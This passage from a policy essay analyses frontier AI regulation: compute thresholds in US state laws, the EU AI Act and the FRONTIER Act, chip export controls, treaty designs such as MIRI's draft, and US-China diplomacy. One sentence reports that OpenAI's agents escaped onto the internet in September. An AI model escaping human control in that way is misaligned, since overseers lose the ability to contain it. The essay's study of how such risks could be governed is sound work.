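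Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' threshold definitions as materially identical, so a developer covered in one state will usually be covered in the others if it operates there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. However, a state may not be able to enforce its law against a company with no American office.

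### China's nearest equivalent

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

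China's rules can therefore cover a start-up with a popular chatbot, even if it is far below any Western threshold, but not a laboratory that builds AGI without releasing it. The assessments mostly concern illegal or politically sensitive content, so a service could pass one without anybody checking whether its model might escape human control.

### A federal law, or a ban on state ones

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported. The most relevant bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, then adds two higher tiers based on the previous 36 months:

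- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Only a very large developer would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, but the government could order any frontier developer to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary also describes a pre-emption clause that would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The clause was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

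That clause changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

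At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that states might define AI products differently and leave companies uncertain about which rules apply. This has not yet happened with frontier models in the three states that have passed laws. Utah's failed bill, HB 286, also used the same two thresholds. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The similar wording makes compliance easier, but it leaves the same developers uncovered in every state.

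### Five invented developers

The gaps are easier to see with specific cases. Suppose there are five developers:

1. A large laboratory in San Francisco trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells it across America and Europe. It earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI in three years.
2. A Californian start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It spent $1.5 billion in each of the last two years, but has no revenue and has released nothing.
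3. A Chinese company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, offers it as a chatbot in China and publishes the weights under an open licence. People download it in Europe and America.
4. An eight-person firm in Chicago uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune the Chinese model, weakens its safeguards and sells the result to customers in America and Europe.
5. The US military trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP on its own computers and uses it only for classified work.

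The table includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act for comparison, and treats all three state laws as fully in force.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | China's Measures | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Full duties | Full duties | No, unless it serves the Chinese public | Highest tier |
| Start-up without revenue | Not while it only does research | Lighter duties in California | No | Lowest tier |
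| Chinese open-weight developer | Basic duties, unless it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | No | Yes, for its chatbot | No |
| Small fine-tuning firm | Not as a model provider | No | No | No |
| Military programme | No | No | No | No |

Under the laws now in force, only the large laboratory has to assess and manage catastrophic risks. The start-up has trained a model with twice the compute of the American threshold, but California doesn't require a safety plan from it, and SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it fails to report an incident. The New York and Illinois laws don't apply to it because it doesn't operate in either state. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover the start-up because it spent more than $1 billion last year. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier would not, because that tier also requires revenue. Replacing "both" with "either" in the definition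 would close this gap.

The Chinese developer's case shows the limits of compute thresholds. Its model uses about as much compute as the real Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The EU could impose its full duties if the model matched the most advanced ones or if the Commission designated it. If the company had used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU would presume that the model had systemic risk, but the model would still fall below the American threshold.

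The fine-tuning firm escapes coverage for a different reason. Under the European guidelines, it would become the model's provider only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 200 times what it actually used. Removing safeguards takes very little compute, so this threshold is almost useless for judging whether a modification is dangerous. The AI Act's rules for particular uses could still apply to the firm's product, and ordinary criminal and liability law applies everywhere, but neither requires the firm to check for catastrophic risks before selling the model.

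California's SB 53 counts the original training run towards a frontier model's compute, but it seems to define a frontier developer as one that itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Under that reading, someone who fine-tuned a downloaded 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would be exempt, though courts haven't settled this.

None of the laws covers the military programme, and this is mostly deliberate. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. In the version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage, the definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies are excluded. If the military hired a private laboratory to train the model, the state laws might apply to the laboratory, but SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts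 with a federal contract. The laws would not cover a foreign military programme any better.

### Where to put the line

Lowering the thresholds would close some of these gaps but would also cover many harmless projects. Kumar and Manning forecast that at the end of 2026 there will be about three times as many models above 10²⁵ FLOP as above 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover many more, including the hypothetical Chinese model. It would still miss the small firm unless the law also counted compute that the firm had not used itself.

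Whether the extra coverage is worthwhile depends on what the rule requires. Suppose covering one more project costs $1 million a year, and the rule might prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, the level of property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the project's yearly chance of causing the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, which is surely too much to expect for most small firms. But if the rule only requires a registration form that costs $1,000, a reduction of one in a million is enough. That reduction would also be enough to justify the $1 million rule if the disaster would cost $1 trillion.

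This favours several tiers, with light duties for many projects and heavy ones for a few. The American laws have tiers, but all of them begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer below that line has no duties under them, not even to register. European law begins at a much lower threshold, which is one reason it covers the Chinese developer. If the fine-tuning firm had to register, regulators would at least know it existed, though registration would not make its model safe.

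Setting the line relative to the leading models would keep the number of covered projects manageable, but a dangerous capability doesn't become harmless when better models appear. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the law covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. When the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the line is 5 × 10²⁵ and the model is covered. Once the largest run reaches 5 × 10²⁷, the line rises to 5 × 10²⁶. By then, more companies can afford to train an equally dangerous model, and they can do so without being covered.

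European law has a similar problem because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A provider above the fixed compute threshold could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. SB 53 also focuses California's annual review on developers at the frontier, although legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

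A law could use both kinds of threshold. It would cover any model near the frontier, where nobody yet knows what new dangers to expect, and any model with a capability that regulators already know to be dangerous, however old or cheap the model is. The second part would need reliable tests, and someone would have to run them on models whose developers had no reason to volunteer them for testing.

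Legislators also have to decide who can change a threshold and in which direction. The European Commission can amend its thresholds to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, regulators would have to take the same advances into account, but they could only raise the compute threshold. If better algorithms made a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP as dangerous as today's largest ones, regulators would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

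## Reaching developers in every country

Even a perfect threshold applies only where the government that set it has power. A government can regulate anyone who trains or sells a model in its territory, but it has little power over a foreign laboratory that does neither.

### Moving abroad and catching up

If the United States banned training runs above a certain size, an American developer could move its staff and model weights to a data centre in another country. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors that the restriction doesn't cover. Even if every American developer obeyed, a foreign rival could reach the same capability independently.

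Governments have some ways to stop developers from moving abroad. They can forbid the export of weights and regulate what their citizens do in other countries. Since October 2022, for example, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. These powers don't stop a foreign rival from catching up, because it isn't moving anything out of the country or breaking American law.

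A national halt delays dangerous AI only until the halted developers resume work abroad or a foreign rival catches up, whichever comes first. If moving abroad would take eighteen months and the nearest rival is six months behind, the halt delays dangerous AI by six months, and even a perfect ban on moving would not directly lengthen that delay. The ban could still matter indirectly, because researchers who lost their jobs in the halt might otherwise go to work for the rival.

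Chinese companies have already got around American limits on which chips they could buy by renting chips in other countries. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), an analysis from a Hong Kong news site, cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute expected American chips to provide about 65 per cent of the computing power available for Chinese AI at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that rented abroad. About 30 per cent of China's total would therefore have come from rentals that the original controls did not cover.

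### How much time a halt would buy

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long a partial halt would last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They cite earlier work for these figures rather than calculating them, so the figures are worth checking against other evidence.

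The six-month figure roughly matches Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag by four to seven months, depending on the field.

However, six months is the right estimate of the delay only if the Chinese company, after matching the last American model, advances as fast as the American leader would have. Suppose the leader would have reached some dangerous capability after another year of work, and the Chinese company works at half that speed. It needs six months to draw level and two more years to reach the capability, so the halt delays the capability by eighteen months. Chinese developers might well be slower alone, since they have fewer advanced chips and could no longer learn from new American models. But six months would be too long an estimate if unemployed American researchers joined them, or if a Chinese laboratory had a better model that it hadn't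 released.

There is less evidence for the figure of a couple of years. Of the twelve developers on Epoch's 2025 list of very large models, only Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia are outside the United States and China. Aramco's largest known model used about a fortieth of the training compute of Grok-3. If Aramco could increase its effective compute sixfold each year, through more chips and better algorithms, it would close that gap in about two years. With threefold growth, it would need nearly three and a half years. I made up these growth rates, and a halt would probably lower the real ones by ending much of the research that smaller developers borrow from.

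However, a developer in Paris or Riyadh could start from downloaded Chinese weights instead of from scratch. I therefore think the estimate of a couple of years could easily be too optimistic unless the two governments also controlled who got the chips.

### Conditions on access to a large market

A government with a large market can influence foreign developers by allowing companies to sell AI there only if they meet its safety requirements. Each company then compares the cost of compliance with what it earns in that market. If maintaining a separate version for one region would be awkward, the company may apply the same safety practices everywhere. The European Union's AI Act works partly this way, since it covers foreign companies that put their models on the European market.

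The worst penalty available is exclusion from the market, so this method can't make a company accept a rule that would cost it more than the market is worth. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in Europe. It would spend $100 million on tests to keep $5 billion in sales. But if Europe told it to stop trying to build AGI, which it expected to earn hundreds of billions, it would leave. In 2024, Meta withheld some new Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and kept developing them.

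Market access also gives no leverage over a military programme or a laboratory with nothing to sell, and little over a company that publishes its weights for free. A government could go further and exclude goods made using unapproved AI from its market, which would put pressure on the developer's business customers too. Customs officers would have trouble enforcing this, because a car designed with an unapproved model looks like any other car.

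### Control of chips and chipmaking equipment

Chips offer leverage over developers that don't need foreign customers. It could work in four steps:

1. A government finds a point in the supply chain that few companies control. NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features.
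2. The government requires a licence for sales abroad. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made products that rely on American technology.
3. The licence sets conditions, such as keeping the chips in a declared building, admitting inspectors or meeting a safety standard.
4. A buyer who breaks the conditions gets no more chips, spare parts or repairs.

The United States already does the first two and some of the third, but mainly to stay ahead of China. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford without promising to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

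The United States tightened its chip controls just before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Under a Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November, data centres outside China need American permission before renting computing power from American chips to Chinese companies, HK01 reports. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a special licence, unless the buyer is American. NVIDIA then asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing its chips to several South-East Asian countries, which shows how quickly control over one supplier can affect others. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that NVIDIA's H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, that Chinese companies had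 ordered few of them, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind.

A bill in Congress could add further controls by requiring foreign companies, including ASML, to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. HK01 reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has urged Congress to pass a bill on equipment exports from allied countries and another that would require exported chips to verify their location. Location verification would be useful for a safety agreement as well as for trade restrictions.

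Those two uses of chip controls conflict, though. If China expects the United States to withhold its best chips regardless, the controls give it no reason to accept safety inspections. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to offer to sell a rival more of them in return for verified safety measures. The controls can also provoke retaliation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and China has its own leverage through exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Both uses also depend on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips, which may not last.

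### Why states stay out of treaties

The third approach is a treaty that rewards members and penalises states that don't join. A treaty normally can't bind a government that hasn't accepted it, so the terms have to make joining more attractive than staying out.

The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) explains why this is difficult. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In a simple version of the theory, there are N identical states. A state that restrains itself loses c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If k states join and restrain themselves, each member ends up with kb − c and each outsider with kb.

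Let N = 20, b = 1 and c = 3.5. No state restrains itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all twenty restrained themselves, each would end up with 16.5. But a state that left would still benefit from the other nineteen states' restraint and lose nothing, so it would have 19. The same reasoning then applies to each remaining state.

Members stop leaving when only four remain. Each of the four has a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would gain only 3 each at a cost of 3.5, so they would give up too, and the one that left would get nothing. In general, the stable number of members is c/b rounded up to a whole number. The sixteen outsiders get 4 each without doing anything. Total gains across all twenty states are 66 out of a possible 330.

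Requiring a minimum number of members can help. If the treaty takes effect only once all twenty states ratify, each knows that it would lose the 16.5 by refusing. But if nineteen have ratified and one refuses, the nineteen would still gain 15.5 each by going ahead without it. The holdout can guess that they will, so the threat to abandon the treaty isn't very credible.

Trade measures change the calculation more reliably. Suppose an outsider loses 0.2 for every member that refuses to trade with it. A state that joins loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so it needs at least 2.5 from restored trade. With five members, restored trade is worth only 1, so a sixth state prefers to stay out. With thirteen, it is worth 2.6, so a fourteenth joins, and every remaining state then has a stronger reason to follow. A clause that delays the treaty until fourteen states have ratified would get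 it past this tipping point, because no state would bear the losses of joining before enough others had committed.

This example assumes that the members lose nothing by refusing to trade. In reality they lose customers and suppliers, so an outsider may doubt that they will keep up the sanctions.

AGI also differs from the example because, if one uncovered project could cause a catastrophe, a state that stayed out of the treaty could lose most of the protection itself. That removes much of the temptation to free-ride, but only if the state's government believes in the danger. A government that thinks AGI is safe, or that the first state to build it will rule the others, may see no benefit in the treaty, so penalties would have to outweigh everything it hopes to gain from AGI.

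### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it, and only if those states accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Members then had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. The restrictions also covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

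Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to pay for their switch to substitutes through a special fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the protocol.

An AI treaty could copy much of this. Advanced chips are physical goods that come from a few suppliers, so members could refuse to sell them to states that haven't joined. The treaty could take effect only after the states that hold most of the world's AI chips ratify it. Members could also offer poorer states cheap access to approved AI.

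But states had much stronger reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. The American government estimated in 1988 that the protocol's benefits to the United States would be more than a hundred times the costs, and even acting alone would have been worthwhile. Industry could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas no obvious substitute exists for the power that some governments expect from AGI. A small country that kept using the old chemicals would have done little damage to the ozone layer, but a single dangerous AGI project in a small country might cause a great deal of harm.

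Cheating was also easier to notice. In 2018, scientists reported, based on air samples, that somebody was making CFC-11, a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The violation occurred despite universal membership. An illegal training run leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to look for chips, electricity use and people willing to talk.

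### The Financial Action Task Force

A group of states can also pressure outsiders without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and has experts assess how well countries follow them. It has about forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies.

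Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they fix them. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks treat customers in listed countries as riskier, and may charge them more or refuse to deal with them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average.

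An equivalent body for AI could list states that don't supervise their developers properly, and chip sellers and cloud companies could then treat buyers in those states as high-risk. It could begin with a few countries and wouldn't need every parliament to ratify anything.

The FATF's results also show that rules can exist on paper without being applied. By its own 2022 assessment, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. About half of the countries it assessed had suitable laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were doing so effectively. A similar result for AI would leave many developers subject to laws that nobody enforced. North Korea has tolerated being on the FATF's black list for years. The financial system can survive one such holdout, but a single country with enough chips might be able to undermine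 AI safety.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement meant to reach holdouts too. It would begin with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council to run it and could admit other powerful states to the council. Any country could join the agreement, but keeping the council small would make it easier to change the rules quickly.

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Most people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as today's leading models. GPT-5 used an estimated 66 times the draft's limit, and even DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous and better algorithms will make models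 of any given size more capable.

To enforce the limits, members would find existing chips through company records, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips equivalent to more than sixteen NVIDIA H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to do some of the work.

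If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a cluster at the sixteen-chip limit would need about eighteen days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. So a group with an unmonitored cluster could secretly do a training run that should have had approval, but would need years to do a forbidden one. Eighty chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. They would cost only around $2.5 million, and their owners could split them between five legal clusters and train over the internet, though slow connections would delay the training. Inspectors would therefore have to look for quite small groups of chips, and for clusters that were working together.

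The draft offers outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. If they refuse, members can restrict their supply of chips and chipmaking inputs, impose sanctions or deny visas. As a last resort, members could disrupt a dangerous project, which is close to using sabotage as a deterrent.

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the two countries could either bring in other potential developers or suppress their work, if it were very concerned about superintelligence. This seems plausible while the two countries and their allies supply most of the chips. But neither government currently seems worried enough to give up its own most advanced AI projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist, and they include a staged plan for building up to the full agreement.

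### Certifying countries instead of stopping AGI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less restrictive design. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how governments supervise AI, then certify the countries that met them, rather than individual companies or models. A national regulator would license and inspect developers, much as national aviation authorities supervise airlines under international standards.

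Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that both bans could be conditions of certification. This would help with the problem in Barrett's theory, because each new member would make staying out more expensive for countries that haven't joined.

| | MIRI's draft | Jurisdictional certification |
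|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if it meets national rules based on the international standard |
| Who checks developers | The coalition, with independent checks by the United States and China | National regulators, which the international body assesses |
| Military projects | Included | Excluded |
| Pressure on outsiders | Chip controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption | Limits on trade in AI-related goods and chips |

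A government would give up far less under certification, so more governments would probably agree to it. Countries could also begin with modest standards and raise them as they learned more. But certification would work only as well as the standards and the national regulators. A government that wanted its own companies to win could pass a law that looked strict and then inspect those companies leniently, as the FATF's results suggest. It could also shield a project from inspection by making it military.

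MIRI's draft would avoid some of these problems by banning large training runs by anyone. But states would need to trust inspections far more, because a state that obeyed could lose a decisive advantage to one that cheated. Certification could be enough if researchers find reliable ways to test whether an AGI is safe. Otherwise, regulators wouldn't know what to certify, and the case for a halt would be much stronger.

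### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they are still far from either design. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

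Xi was in the United States that week, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The governments seemed to disagree even about what to call the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quoted the White House as saying that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement still said "artificial intelligence".

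Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

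When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a military laboratory could comply with it while training an AGI without any safety tests.

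It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account by early December. They may have met without announcing it, or postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Trump's own position is unclear. VOA reports that at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence but also said the technology needed careful watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. These statements could be consistent if he wants each country to regulate its own companies. That approach would rule out international inspectors,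 but the two governments could still agree to adopt similar national rules.

The United Nations includes many more countries but has even less power over developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence for governments without telling them what policies to adopt, and the dialogue lets them discuss it. Both are limited to non-military uses, and neither can license laboratories or inspect data centres.

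So far, nothing the United States and China have announced requires any developer to test a model, limit its training, admit an inspector or report an accident. Even their incident channel may depend on reports that companies don't have to make to their national governments. California's law, for example, requires companies to report to the state rather than the federal government. If another company's AI escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in September, American officials might not know in time to warn China. They would also have to decide whether the escape was serious enough for an alert.

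In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could first choose one dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and each require its own companies to test for it. This wouldn't need foreign inspectors or a new treaty, but it would miss laboratories that never release their models unless the governments also required the test during training.

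## Keeping the rules effective for decades

A safety rule can lose its effect in two ways. Technical decay happens when the rule stays in force but technology changes until dangerous projects fall outside it. Institutional decay happens when governments repeal the rule, ignore it or leave the treaty that contains it. Protecting a rule against one kind of decay can expose it to the other. If officials can quickly tighten a threshold to keep up with technology, they can usually loosen it quickly too, whereas a rule that nobody can weaken may be just as hard to update.

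### How fast a compute threshold decays

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For now, nobody can legally build the model. But developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so each year they need less compute to reach the same capability. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches the treaty's limit after

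years = ln(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ ln(g).

In this example, the compute needed today is 100 times the limit. The table shows the results for four rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 10²⁴ | Extra years if the limit is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |

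Even a thousandfold stricter limit on training compute might stay effective only a few years longer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four set an upper limit on training compute, and the limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty to 10²⁷ in two others. The lowest limit would stay effective about six years longer than the highest if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and about two and a half years longer if it falls sixteenfold.

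A limit on compute still slows progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year, and cites an estimate that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year. If efficiency triples each year, the two trends together are equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in compute. With compute frozen, only the tripling remains, so progress that would otherwise take five years would take about twelve. If efficiency improved sixteenfold each year, though, a freeze would stretch five years of progress to only about eight.

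### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their data covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. It fits a line through the models that were the most efficient to train at the time, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

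Some of the gap may reflect a real acceleration, since post-training improved a great deal in those years. But reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. Developers also tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which makes the models look more capable for their size than they are. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought 16 to 26 times a year was a reasonable, or slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given test score is falling.

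Another method is to find a newer model that matches an older one and compare their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper led by Ho, uses this to check its main estimate. It finds yearly reductions in compute ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few examples. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

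*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. One of the three is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Treaty drafters need to know how soon a smaller developer could reproduce a known dangerous capability. MIRI's figure describes this kind of catching up, so it is more relevant than an average over the 2010s. But the highest estimates probably exaggerate how fast a threshold would lose its effectiveness during a halt, because smaller developers could no longer learn from the leaders' new models.

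### Whether a halt would slow the decay

Stopping large training runs might also slow the invention of better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the value of an innovation can depend heavily on how much compute a developer uses. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, but for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same period. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer.

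Researchers who can run only small experiments would therefore struggle to tell which of their ideas work in large models. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), engineers at leading companies report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scales.

However, small experiments can still produce important ideas. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. During a halt, researchers might accumulate promising ideas and test them at scale when the halt ended or somebody broke it.

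Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A treaty body could prepare for reductions that follow a steady trend, but it might get no warning of another invention like the transformer.

### Chips that escape control

A compute threshold only works if governments can find the chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres. But in *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If inspectors tracked 99 per cent of ten million chips, they would still miss 100,000, and training a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000. States that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand,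 or refuse to let anyone count those at their military sites.

Chips already sold become less of a problem as they wear out or fall behind newer ones, which usually takes a few years. But new chips give more computing power for the same money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this improvement at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this would reduce the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold each year. A project that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in a little over three years.

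America's leverage over chips will also shrink if other countries make their own. By the Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier, about 35 per cent of the computing power available for Chinese AI at the end of 2027 would come from chips that aren't American. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to raise that share. A treaty that included China would be less vulnerable to this shift, because inspectors could monitor Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

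Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already delivered to buyers. New ways to make chips have historically taken decades to mature, so he thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make advanced chips without an enormous factory. The greater danger over the next few years is probably that more countries will learn to use the existing methods.

### Training over the internet

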